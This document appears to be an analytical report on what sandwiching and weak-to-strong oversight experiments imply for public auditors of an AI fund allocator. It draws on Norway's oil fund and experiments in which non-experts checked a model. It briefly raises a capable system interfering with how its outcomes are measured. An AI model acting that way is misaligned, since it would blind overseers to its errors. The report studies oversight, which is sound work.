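# What sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments imply for public auditors of an AI investment manager

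## The auditor who knows less than the manager, and how experiments imitate that position

Most countries have a supreme audit institution, an office independent of the government that examines how public bodies use public money and reports its findings to parliament and the public. Where the state owns an investment fund, that office may have to audit the fund, and its staff will often know less about investing than the people they audit. The gap could be much wider if an AI system, here called an *allocator*, decides how to invest the fund's capital, because it might know more finance and economics than anyone the office could hire.

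Since 2022, AI safety researchers have run experiments in which a layperson or a small AI model judges or trains a more capable model, while the experimenters know the right answers. These experiments come closer than anything else to measuring what an auditor who knows less than the manager would catch, though nobody designed them with auditors in mind.

### What a public auditor checks

INTOSAI, the international organisation of audit offices, divides public-sector auditing into financial, compliance and performance audit in its standard for members, *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019). For a fund, these audits examine its figures, its compliance with its mandate and its reasoning.

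To check the figures, the auditor establishes that the fund owns what its accounts list, at values the accounting rules allow. This involves asking the custodian bank to confirm the holdings and recalculating the totals. To check the mandate, the auditor compares what the fund did with what the law and the owner permit. If the mandate caps shares at 70% of the fund, for example, the auditor adds up the value of the shares and compares it with the cap. Neither job is trivial, since even valuing an unlisted office block takes judgment, but a careful person with a rulebook can do most of the work without predicting interest rates.

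Checking the reasoning behind a decision is different because it can require expertise the auditor lacks. INTOSAI describes performance audit as an examination of whether institutions work economically, efficiently and effectively, which for a fund includes whether its investment decisions were well founded. Suppose the allocator proposes to move 2% of the fund out of government bonds and into toll roads and power grids, because its model of inflation implies that bonds and shares will fall together more often over the next decade. The auditor can confirm the 2%, confirm that the mandate allows toll roads, and redo the arithmetic. But judging whether the inflation model is credible requires knowledge of economics, and rereading the proposal will not help an auditor who cannot tell a good model of inflation from a bad one.

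Performance audits make this worse, because the office needs the most expertise there and has the least guidance. In a financial audit, the fund measures itself against the accounting rules, and the auditor tests that measurement. In a performance audit, INTOSAI notes, the auditor normally does the measuring. The auditor also has to choose criteria that are objective and that the report's readers can understand, and no rulebook defines "well founded".

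Auditors who lack expertise usually hire an expert. INTOSAI allows this if the auditor obtains evidence of the expert's competence, independence and quality of work, but the office remains solely responsible for the report. This works for a fund with human managers because the office can hire other people with the same skill. If an AI manager is better than every available expert, the office can only hire people who know more than its own staff but less than the AI manager. It could also consult another AI system, but it would then need evidence of that system's competence. An office that cannot gather enough evidence may honestly say so and disclaim an opinion, but doing so every year would provide little oversight.

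### The sandwiching design

AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of finding methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge or train a more capable AI system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call for supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Testing such a method directly would require a system more capable than any person, and nobody could then grade the result.

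Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way round this. She started from the language model GPT-3, which had absorbed enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on the internet but did not reliably do so. A user who knew less medicine than the model could not easily tell whether it was doing its best. Cotra suggested choosing tasks where the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. She called this *sandwiching*. In one of her examples, which is close to the fund's situation, researchers train a model to answer long economics questions with the help of economists, then try to match that performance using only people who know very little economics.

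The design has three roles, which Bowman and colleagues spell out.

- The *non-experts* understand what the task is and make an honest effort at it, but they lack some skill or knowledge without which they cannot do it, or check it, alone.
- The *model* has most of the needed knowledge, and nobody assumes that it will use that knowledge reliably as its users wish.
- The *experts* can do the task and judge it. They take no part until the non-experts have finished, and then they grade.

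Experts must not be involved until the end, because if an economist gives hints along the way, the experiment no longer shows what people without an economist can achieve. In the discussion under her post, Cotra agreed with a reader that experts, and any data from them, should stay entirely out of the training, and said she should have stressed this more. The non-experts may use almost any other help. Cotra's list includes models that explain technical terms, dividing a problem among many people, and better training for the human judges. The non-experts also have to decide for themselves when their method is good enough to rely on. Bowman and colleagues describe the goal as getting this right on the first attempt, before any expert has looked.

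These experiments need an answer key, a set of correct answers that the experimenters hold and the weak supervisor does not see. Without one, the experimenters cannot tell a supervisor whom the model has misled from one who is right, because both accept the model's answer and feel confident. The key can come from experts who grade the work at the end or, more cheaply, from a dataset with known answers. Bowman and colleagues used a dataset in the first trial of the idea, in which people questioning a chat model did better than either the model or the people alone. Such datasets favour questions with one agreed answer, so they are less suited to testing how well a supervisor can judge something like a proposal to buy toll roads.

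In an audit of an allocator, the office plays the non-expert and the allocator plays the model, but nobody plays the expert, which makes the results hard to transfer. Cotra anticipated this difficulty in an appendix that asks what happens once a model beats all humans at stock-picking. One check she tentatively suggested is to give the same tools to ordinary people and to top hedge fund analysts, and see whether the models they train behave alike. If they do, the models' behavior depends mostly on the tools, and the missing expertise matters less. An audit office could copy this with a team of its own staff and a team of retired portfolio managers, though agreement would prove little if both teams fell for the same bad argument.

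Another of Cotra's checks is hindsight. Recognising a good outcome after a year is easier than picking the share beforehand, so later prices can serve as a partial answer key. Cotra liked this for research but found it alarming as the only safeguard, partly because very capable systems might one day interfere with how outcomes are measured. A simpler objection for an auditor is that well-founded investments can lose money and careless ones can make it. The fund has also already spent the capital by the time the evidence arrives.

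One sceptical reader replied to Cotra that business owners have struggled for centuries to get good contracts out of lawyers who know more law than they do, and that no good solution exists in practice. This seems right as history, and it should lower hopes for a protocol that makes expertise unnecessary. It is less clear that it counts against running the experiments, because a business owner rarely learns how good the contract could have been, whereas a sandwiching experiment provides that comparison.

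Researchers still use this design with far stronger models. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had non-experts direct models such as GPT-5 in writing the requirements for a website, and scored the result against a reference document. In their large-scale runs, one language model simulated the non-expert and another did the grading, so people played little part. Their account of why supervisors are weak is still useful because it includes lack of time and attention as well as lack of expertise. An auditor who could master any single proposal may still have a few hundred to review.

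### Judging a system and training one

"Oversight" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. A supervisor can judge a system's output, accepting or rejecting its answers, or supply labels from which the system learns and then be concerned with how it behaves afterwards. In a December 2023 post, *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh draws a closely related distinction between methods that strengthen the overseer and methods that get a strong student to learn the right lesson from a weak teacher's faulty labels. Ansh uses "scalable oversight" only for the first kind of method, while Bowman and colleagues define it broadly enough to include both.

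In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones and measured how far the strong models outperformed the weak ones. They expressly distinguished this from improving human supervision. At the fund, an auditor is judging when she reads a proposal about toll roads and decides whether to object. In training, the office marks a thousand old proposals as sound or flawed, and the allocator's developer adjusts the system until it reproduces the marks or, with luck, improves on them.

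Training could reduce the allocator's mistakes without helping the auditor identify which of this year's proposals contain the remaining ones. Burns and colleagues could check their student models against correct answers, but they note that nobody will have such answers for tasks beyond human evaluation. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a companion post to their paper, calls relying on the method without that check a "leap of faith" and expresses reluctance to take it.

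Auditing is mainly judging. INTOSAI wants auditors to be independent and to look independent, and an audit office that had trained the allocator would be assessing its own work. Training could still be involved in other ways. The office might train its own checking model on its staff's verdicts, and the companion post proposes using models trained this way to evaluate others. Or the developer might train the allocator on past audit reports, with or without the office's approval.

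### Two hundred proposals

To illustrate what success at judging would be, suppose that the allocator submits 200 allocation proposals a year and that 20 of them are flawed. These figures are invented. A proposal is flawed if people who fully understood it would have turned it down on the evidence available that day, whether or not it later made money. Rejecting a proposal means making a formal finding against it.

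An auditor who approves all 200 proposals is right about the 180 sound ones and wrong about the 20 flawed ones, and so reaches 90% accuracy without reading any of them. Two other numbers measure the auditor's skill properly. The *detection rate* is the share of flawed proposals the auditor rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound proposals the auditor rejects.

| Auditor | Flawed rejected (of 20) | Sound rejected (of 180) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
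|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Rejects half at random | 10 | 90 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Probing | 14 | 36 | 70% | 20% | 79% |
| Reluctant | 8 | 9 | 40% | 5% | 89.5% |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 180 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The probing auditor finds 14 of the 20 flaws but scores lower on accuracy than the one who approves every proposal without opening a file. Compared with blanket approval, each flaw caught adds one correct verdict and each false alarm removes one, so an auditor scores higher only if he catches more flaws than he raises false alarms. Accuracy is a severe test when there are nine sound proposals for every flawed one, and it is the wrong way to judge an auditor.

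Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. An auditor who rejects every proposal detects every bad one, and an auditor who rejects at random will, on average, reject good and bad proposals at the same rate. The gap between the two rates therefore shows an ability to tell good proposals from bad. Signal detection theory, the standard treatment of such yes-or-no tasks, separates this ability from willingness to object. An article in Acoustics Today (2021) gives the example of a conservative observer, who hesitates to report a signal however well he can hear it.

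The probing and reluctant auditors in the table differ in this way. Suppose an auditor's suspicion follows one bell curve for sound proposals and another, equally wide, for flawed ones, with centres about 1.4 standard deviations apart. An auditor who objects at a moderate level of suspicion then gets roughly the results in the probing row. One who can tell flawed proposals from sound ones equally well, but waits for stronger suspicion, gets roughly those in the reluctant row. The reluctant auditor is about ten points more accurate but lets six more flawed proposals through.

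*Analysis of Diagnostic Tasks in Accounting Research Using Signal Detection Theory* (2005) makes this criticism of accounting research, most of which scored judgments by percentage correct and so did not control for the judge's bias towards one answer. In *A signal detection theory approach to analyzing the efficiency and effectiveness* (1998), Karim and Siegel applied the theory to audits for management fraud. They took into account how common fraud is and what each kind of error costs, and concluded that the auditor must accept a disproportionate number of false alarms. How many are worth accepting depends on the stakes. Moving from the reluctant row to the probing one catches 6 more flaws but adds 27 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed flaw costs the fund more than four and a half times as much as a needless objection.

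The audit office could not fill in this table itself. It would know that it had made 50 findings, but not that 14 were justified or that it had missed 6 flaws. Only someone who knows the correct answers can compute the rates, which is why laboratory experiments are worth consulting.

Laboratory scores need careful reading because experimenters often report accuracy on sets where right and wrong answers are about equally common. Burns and colleagues roughly balanced the classes in their language tasks. On a balanced set, 75% accuracy could mean 70% detection with 20% false alarms, 55% with 5%, or 95% with 45%. Applied to the 200 proposals, the first combination would catch 14 flaws and raise 36 false alarms, the second 11 and 9, and the third 19 and 81. An audit office therefore can't work out from the accuracy score alone how many flaws it would catch or how many false alarms it would have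 to investigate.

Even where an experiment gives both rates, multiplying them by 20 and 180 only restates its result in an auditor's units and does not forecast what an auditor would catch. The participants mostly answered exam or reading questions, and many of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. A person who encounters a flaw in one of every ten proposals may also grow less watchful than one who encounters a flaw in every second answer.

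## Norway's oil fund: what a public auditor can check today

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil and gas revenue in shares, bonds, property and renewable energy. It held NOK 21,268 billion, or about $2.1 trillion, at the end of 2025. The fund shows what a small group of public supervisors can check when several hundred investment professionals manage the money. Its owner has also commissioned outside reviews of those professionals' skill since 2009. Because people still make the investment decisions, the fund can't show directly how an audit of an AI allocator would go.

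### Who examines what

*Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund (GPFG)* (Døskeland and Sjuve, 2025) describes the relationship between the fund's owner and its manager. The Ministry of Finance, acting as owner, writes the mandate and sets a benchmark, an index of shares and bonds that shows roughly what the fund would earn if the manager made no choices of its own. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund through its investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). NBIM may depart from the benchmark to try to beat it, and the fund's return minus the benchmark's is the *active return*. The mandate limits the expected yearly volatility of the active return, known as the *tracking error*, to 1.25%.

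| Body | Who chooses it | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Finance | The government | NBIM's results and its compliance with the mandate, partly through outside reviews |
| Supervisory Council of Norges Bank | Parliament | The bank's governance, controls and compliance; it also approves the accounts and the budget |
| External auditor (EY) | The Supervisory Council | The accounts, and some climate and sustainability figures |
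| National Audit Office | Parliament | The central government's accounts, and how well ministries do their jobs |
| Parliament (the Storting) | Voters | The reports of the other bodies, and testimony at hearings |

The mandate gives these bodies a limit on risk but no measurable target for returns. In *The Government Pension Fund 2026*, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance (2026) states the objective as the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk. An auditor can compare the tracking error with the 1.25% limit, but nobody knows what the highest possible return was. According to IPE, a trade publication for pension investors, a panel of professors advised the ministry in 2022 to set a clear target for active returns, but Døskeland and Sjuve still describe a mandate without one.

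Norges Bank's Supervisory Council comes closest to being the fund's standing auditor. According to its report for 2025 (Supervisory Council, 2026), it has 15 members, whom parliament elects for four-year terms, and an office of seven staff with backgrounds in fields such as auditing, law and investment management. The Council spent NOK 48.2 million in 2025, which covered EY's fees and supervision of the central bank's other work as well as the fund. Managing the fund cost NOK 7.5 billion that year.

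The Council receives the minutes of every meeting of the bank's Executive Board and may ask for more information. But it can review only the processes and documents behind the Board's discretionary decisions, not the decisions themselves. On a plain reading, the Council could ask whether NBIM followed its own procedures before buying a toll road, but not whether the purchase was a good idea.

EY checks the fund's figures and concluded that its 2025 accounts gave a true and fair view of its position. EY goes through the results with the National Audit Office of Norway, which can use them in its own audit of the state's accounts. The office lists performance audits among its duties in *About us* and says that it follows INTOSAI's standards. Parliament can also order the office to carry out a special audit.

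The Council hires consultants when a question requires expertise its office lacks. For example, the accounting firm BDO reviewed how NBIM values investments that are not traded on an exchange, and Deloitte reviewed how it manages climate risk. Both found that the bank met the mandate's requirements, and both recommended improvements. But the Council did not ask either firm to judge whether NBIM had bought the right buildings or held shares in the right companies.

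One review shows how much such work depends on what the manager discloses. In 2024 the consultancy Menon Economics examined the fund's investments in Israel for the Supervisory Council and concluded that Norges Bank was complying with its mandate and guidelines. From August 2025 the bank took new measures, and the Council learned that NBIM had apparently had more freedom than the review had revealed. It could sell holdings because of risk without waiting for a recommendation from the fund's ethics council. The Supervisory Council asked why nobody had mentioned this during the review. The bank answered that the rules had not changed and that such judgments had always been part of managing the fund, but acknowledged that it may not have explained this well enough.

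Menon may well have been right about compliance. A reviewer can check a manager against every rule and still not learn how much the rules allow. An office auditing an AI allocator would face the same problem, because it would rely on the developer, or on the system itself, for information about what the system can do and when it does it.

### Why a fee was easier to fault

The National Audit Office once criticised the fund's management in unusually strong terms over a fee. *Norway's auditor slams manager fees as 'reprehensible'* describes the case. This undated article on the trade website Top1000funds.com was written when the fund held about NOK 3 trillion. Norges Bank had paid a Malaysian firm, Pheim Asset Management, about NOK 500 million to manage a mandate of NOK 3.3 billion, a fee of 15%. The fee would have been about NOK 900 million, or 27%, if the parties had not renegotiated the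 original contract.

The office called it reprehensible that the bank had signed a performance-fee contract with no upper limit. It also criticised the ministry for not following up the bank's agreements with external managers. Hilde Singsaas, a state secretary at the ministry, replied that the best managers are expensive and that when they had earned large fees, the fund had earned far more.

To make its finding, the office needed the contract and a record of the payment. Anyone who reads the contract can see that it put no cap on what the bank might have to pay, and that was a fault from the day the bank signed, however the shares performed later. To fault Pheim's investments, the office would have had to show that a competent manager with the same information would have chosen differently, which nobody can read off a document. Singsaas's defence depended on the manager's skill, but the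 office didn't need to rebut it, because the missing cap would have been a fault even if Pheim had deserved the full payment.

The finding did involve some judgment. There is a respectable case against caps, because a manager who has reached the maximum fee gains nothing by earning more for the client. Døskeland and Sjuve also give Singsaas some general support, though not for this contract. They find that external managers have produced most of the fund's active return from picking securities, even after relatively high costs. But the office relied on the standard that a public body should know its maximum liability before it signs, which people can understand without financial training.

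Fees of this kind are still large. External managers run only about 5% of the fund, but the bank budgeted NOK 4.4 billion for them in 2026, more than half of it for performance fees. The Supervisory Council plans a major review this year of how the bank selects and controls these managers. An AI allocator would also have terms that an auditor could read in this way, such as what the state pays the developer, which markets the system may enter and who has the authority to stop it.

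### Hiring professors to judge the manager

The ministry lacks the expertise to judge the harder question, whether NBIM invests well, so it has paid for outside help. In 2009, after the fund's active management had lost money in the financial crisis, it hired three finance professors, Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer. Their *Overall Summary of the report «Evaluation of Active Management»* compares the fund's monthly active returns from January 1998 to September 2009 with ten *factors*. A factor is a type of risk that many securities share and that investors expect to be paid for taking. One of the ten was the difference in return between "value" shares, which are cheap relative to measures such as profits, and "growth" shares. Another reflected how easily investors could trade. An investor can get exposure to many such factors by following a simple rule, so a return that comes from them is weak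 evidence of insight.

The professors found that exposure to these factors explained about 70% of the active returns. They also found that active management accounted for less than 1% of the variance of the fund's total return, and the benchmark accounted for the rest. The ministry's choice of benchmark therefore mattered far more than NBIM's active management. Dahlquist and Ødegaard (2018) later reached a similar view in *A Review of Norges Bank's Active Management of the Government Pension Fund* and called the fund a "mega index fund".

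Ang and colleagues thought the risks NBIM had taken suited an investor who could wait out bad years, but they wanted the owner to choose them openly and put them in the benchmark as far as possible. This would also help an auditor, because risks the manager had taken at its own discretion would become written instructions to check against. The professors also showed that data from before the worst months of 2008 were enough to estimate how badly active returns would suffer if the factors moved as they did in those months. Someone with the right training could therefore have warned of the exposure, even though nobody could have forecast the crash.

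Further reviews followed in 2014, 2018 and 2022. The latest review, by Døskeland and Sjuve, covers 1998 to 2024. They put the average active return at 0.27% a year before costs and 0.19% after, and calculate that active management had added about NOK 402 billion after costs by the end of 2024. They attribute only 5 of the 27 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of yearly active return to common factors.

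This figure probably differs from the 70% of 2009 because the two measure different things. The older one appears to measure how closely active returns rose and fell with the factors, while the newer one measures how much the factors added to the average return. A portfolio can rise and fall with a factor every month and still earn almost nothing from it over 27 years. The later review also used different factors and 15 more years of data. An audit office with no finance specialist could easily quote either figure as the share of NBIM's results that took no skill, and it would reach opposite conclusions depending on which one it chose.

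The most useful part of the 2025 review for an auditor is a case where the experts did fault an investment judgment. In recent years NBIM's top-level allocation strategy had held fewer shares than the benchmark. Døskeland and Sjuve objected that shares usually earn more than bonds over long periods, so the position should be expected to earn less than the benchmark. They saw no reason to think NBIM was better than other investors at timing the stock market. NBIM described such positions in its documents partly as risk management, but a fund that can wait decades and rarely needs cash is better placed to accept the risk of market falls for a higher expected return than to give up return to avoid that risk.

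The reviewers then tested the risk-management explanation. If NBIM had been offsetting risk elsewhere in the fund, its other portfolios should have been unusually exposed to the stock market, but the equity portfolio's exposure had also fallen. The fund's reduced exposure to the market cost it about 13 basis points a year from 2021 to 2024, more than the 11 the reviewers attribute to skill after costs. They say such a position needs a clear justification in advance, however it turns out.

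An auditor would want to examine a proposal to buy toll roads the same way, by taking the manager's stated reason, working out what else would have to be true if that were the real reason, and checking whether it is. A non-specialist could probably follow each step once it was written down, but it took people who knew how the parts of a portfolio should fit together to think of the test.

Relying on outside reviewers has weaknesses. Most of their data came from NBIM, some of it unpublished. The pool of suitable people also seems small, since Døskeland sat on the 2022 panel as well. And the ministry gets a full review only every three to five years, so the reviewers assess strategies and cannot catch a bad proposal before the money is spent. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Annual white paper on the Government Pension Fund*, the ministry set up an Expert Council in 2025 as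 a standing source of advice, and the council has recommended a comprehensive review of the investment strategy every five years. All these arrangements, like any auditor's use of a specialist, depend on finding outsiders who know about as much as the manager.

### Why returns make a poor answer key

Cotra suggested using later prices as a partial answer key. Outside reviewers are still needed, because it takes a long time to tell from a fund's returns whether its manager is any good.

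The *information ratio* is a manager's average yearly active return divided by the yearly volatility of that return. Call the average μ and the volatility σ, so that the ratio is IR = μ/σ, and suppose for now that each year is independent of the last. The average over T years then has a standard error of σ/√T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, the usual measure of whether a result could be chance:

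t = μ / (σ/√T) = IR × √T, and therefore T = (t / IR)²

A common threshold is t = 2, which a manager with no skill would exceed by luck about 2% of the time. A manager with a ratio of 0.5, which would be a good result for a professional, takes (2/0.5)² = 16 years to reach that threshold. A manager with a ratio of 0.25 takes 64 years.

Even these waiting times are optimistic. After 16 years, a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has an *expected* t-statistic of 2, so the actual t-statistic will fall below 2 about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the expected t-statistic must be about 2.84. The table gives the waiting times for both expected values, including those for the ratios that Døskeland and Sjuve report for the fund.

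| Information ratio | Years for an even chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.42 (the fund before costs, 1998–2024) | 23 | 46 |
| 0.31 (the fund after costs, 1998–2024) | 42 | 84 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 129 |

With 27 years of data and a ratio of 0.42, the formula gives the fund a t-statistic of 2.2, which would just pass. But Døskeland and Sjuve report a p-value of 0.20, meaning that a manager with no skill would produce an average at least this far from zero about one time in five. The formula overstates the t-statistic because the fund's active returns were not independent. Each month's return had a correlation of 0.45 with the next, so good and bad months tended to come in runs. If that correlation fades steadily as the gap between months grows, it multiplies the variance of the average by roughly (1 + 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 2.6. The 27 years then carry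 about as much information as ten independent years, and the t-statistic drops to about 1.3, close to what the reviewers found with a more general correction.

So the returns of one of the world's most closely studied funds are not enough to establish whether its manager has skill. Døskeland and Sjuve nevertheless call the record robust, noting that active returns were negative in only seven of 27 years and that several strategies contributed. That is a fair description of past returns, but whether NBIM will repeat them is a separate question. The ministry had to decide without proof of skill. It kept the existing limits on active management, as European Pensions reported in *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*.

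Bad results are just as hard to interpret. From 2017 to 2024 the fund's property investments earned about 2.6 percentage points a year less than the shares and bonds that NBIM had sold to pay for them, at a cumulative cost of around NOK 130 billion. That shortfall is not statistically significant (p = 0.51). An auditor who required statistical proof could not yet make a finding, although the ministry and NBIM both regard the results as weak and NBIM has already changed its strategy.

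The formula also assumes that the manager's skill and the market stay the same, but they can change, as in 2008. Ang and colleagues calculated that active returns up to December 2007 averaged 0.03% a month, with a p-value of 0.01. An auditor then would have had ten years of data and strong statistical evidence of skill. By September 2009, 21 months later, the average had fallen to 0.02% and the p-value had risen to 0.57. The evidence disappeared because many of the earlier gains had come from risks that did badly together in the crisis.

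Managers also change. NBIM has published a new strategy every few years since 2010, and its chief executive serves five-year terms. An AI allocator would probably change faster, because its developer would retrain or replace the underlying model. If a new version arrived every year, most of a 16-year record would come from versions the fund no longer used.

The fund's size also makes its decisions harder to score. An auditor has to compare each decision with what would have happened otherwise, and a very large investor changes the prices on both sides of that comparison. If NBIM buys a large stake in a small company, its own orders push up the price. The purchase then looks profitable on paper, and the fund may find out what the shares were worth to other buyers only when it tries to sell. The benchmark has the same problem because it uses the same market prices. NBIM tries to limit the effect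 by matching trades inside the fund and dealing directly with other large investors, but an auditor still can't observe the market as it would have been without the fund's trades. The distortion may be tiny for the largest companies, but the fund's entire active return is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, so small errors in the comparison matter.

Even the cost of passive management is open to dispute. An index fund of this size would also have to pay for trading and staff, and the higher those assumed costs are, the better active management looks by comparison. Døskeland and Sjuve assume that income from lending out securities would cover them, and note that NBIM assumed higher costs in its own evaluation.

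The reviewers had to choose among imperfect property indices. Using the one they picked, they found that property in general lagged the shares and bonds by 0.87 percentage points a year, and NBIM's properties lagged other investors' by a further 1.83. If the owner should decide how much property to hold, NBIM is to blame only for the second figure, but the reviewers found it unclear who was ultimately responsible.

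All these calculations concern whole portfolios. An auditor looking at the toll-road proposal has a single decision to judge, and its result may not be known for ten years. Døskeland and Sjuve similarly distinguish between picking securities, which involves many bets that each last months, and choosing between types of asset, which involves very few bets that last years. Auditors can use returns to judge the first kind of decision tolerably well, but returns are almost useless for judging the second. This is one reason an audit office might prefer to plant known errors among the proposals and count how many its staff find.

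### AI at the fund

NBIM already uses AI widely, though people still make the investment decisions. At a seminar in March 2026, covered in Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*, officials said around half of its 700 employees were writing their own tools with Anthropic's Claude model. Staff used them mainly to gather information, for instance by monitoring the 7,000 companies in the portfolio for financial and ethical risks, or by rehearsing a contract negotiation. Stian Kirkeberg, NBIM's head of machine learning and AI, said the fund would eventually let AI agents make some decisions while people monitored them. The fund was not doing so yet because the tools still made errors.

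In May, NBIM's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, told parliament's finance committee that all 680 employees now used AI every day (*Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, 2026). He presented AI as a tool for people and announced no transfer of investment decisions to it. He also said that NBIM had cut its trading costs by 30% between 2023 and 2025, saving NOK 4.8 billion, through a range of measures in which AI played a significant part. He put the productivity gain at over 20%, based on employees' own reports.

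Reuters reported that Tangen said the fund had not automated its investment decisions, except that AI helps to analyse when to trade. Trading is a sensible place to start because a fund this large places many orders and learns within hours or days what each one cost, so it can compare methods quickly. Part of the cost is still an estimate, because it includes how far the price moved between the decision to trade and the trade itself. But an auditor could test a claim about trading costs in a year or two, while testing a claim about allocation would take longer than most people's careers.

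Supervision of NBIM's use of AI is at an early stage. NBIM told the Supervisory Council that it manages AI like its other operational risks. It rates the risk as moderate but considers that rating very uncertain, and it lists data quality and dependence on outside suppliers among the weak points. The Council has asked what risk assessments NBIM carries out and has requested a presentation. If an AI agent starts making decisions, the Council will also have to decide whether they count as the Executive Board's discretion, which it may not review, or as one of the bank's processes, which it may.

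If the allocator submitted its 200 proposals under Norway's present arrangements, the supervisors would probably catch most of those that broke a limit, lacked documents or had careless contract terms. They would miss most of those flawed only in their reasoning, unless the ministry hired someone who could build a test like the one Døskeland and Sjuve applied to the missing shares, and that person would usually arrive years after the decision. Norway's case closely resembles the future audit in its institutions, its law and the money at stake, which no laboratory reproduces. It is a poor match in that NBIM's staff are people whose work finance professors can still follow and criticise, and nobody can calculate a detection rate from the Norwegian record.

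## Non-experts who question the model they are checking

Experimenters first tested the method most auditors would start with, which is to question the system, check what it says and decide whether to believe it. The early results were encouraging, but later ones, on questions the participants knew almost nothing about, were less so.

### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. One came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other came from QuALITY, which tests how well a reader has understood a short story of about 5,000 words. Such a story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five, so they needed the model to find the relevant passages.

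A data-labelling company hired five people for each set of questions. They answered 100 questions with a chat assistant and another 100 without outside help. The assistant often made mistakes, but people could ask it anything, and could clear the conversation and start again.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
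| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score alone, and they beat their own unaided scores by much more. They attributed this to how they questioned it. Some asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. Some turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and cleared the model's memory between questions to check whether its answers were consistent. For questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

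The experiment was small, and two of its features made it easier than an audit. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each set who had beaten the model without help. This fits the sandwiching design, which needs supervisors who know less than the model, but it left only four people per set. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which an auditor of an allocator could not expect. That feedback probably didn't matter much, since accuracy improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

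Access to the model also made people more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. On the stories, their confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy of 77%. The combined votes on the exam questions are more worrying, because the four people together reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, and about 16 of those 84 answers were wrong.

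### Answering what one knows and copying the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) questioned whether cross-examination had produced the gain. They obtained the transcripts and counted how many messages people sent before each answer. The peer-reviewed version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), reports that on the exam questions people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. In a repeat with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

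Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. The message counts don't prove this, because a hard question would tend to produce both a long conversation and a wrong answer. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose people either know an exam answer or guess among the four options. To score 57% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they keep the 43% and copy the model on the other 57%, where it is right 57% of the time, they score

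43% + (57% × 57%) ≈ 75%

Bowman and colleagues observed 75%. The match is partly luck, because the model probably did worse than usual on questions that people found hard, and good questioning may have offset this. Still, people could have reached 75% without ever discovering through conversation that the model was wrong.

This strategy catches only errors that fall within what the supervisor knows. More capable models make fewer such errors, and once a model's knowledge covers everything the supervisor knows, the strategy catches none. An auditor who knows the law on motorway concessions would notice if the allocator misstated it in a proposal to buy toll roads. But a very capable allocator would rarely make that mistake, and its remaining errors would mostly concern things the auditor had never learned.

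The message counts showed no such pattern for the stories. Nobody had read the stories beforehand, so people had little knowledge of their own to rely on, but they had the text and could check a quotation against it.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

In Study 1, their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most participants could not answer from memory. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The assistant was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023, which had already answered three of each person's four questions correctly and one incorrectly. The researchers told people that the assistant was usually but not always right, and taught them the questioning techniques from the 2022 experiment.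 People typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

Before talking with the model, the non-experts were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, but the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always copying its answers.

This comparison is too harsh on an auditor, because someone who copies the model every time matches its accuracy but detects none of its errors. Each of the 192 people faced one wrong answer from the model, and 72 of them still reached the right one, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they missed the right answer in about 103 of the 576 cases where the model had it, a false-alarm rate of about 18%. They scored below the model because their false alarms outnumbered the errors they caught. They detected more errors than a copier would, but they were still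 poor at telling good answers from bad. In signal detection terms, their bell curves of suspicion for right and wrong answers were about 0.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.4 for the invented auditors who reviewed 200 proposals.

The 37.5% figure probably overstates what the questioning achieved. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model had given the wrong answer beforehand but supported the right one during the chat, so the participant only had to agree. In another 12, the questioning did not help. Four people, for instance, seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the 192, in which people got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both.

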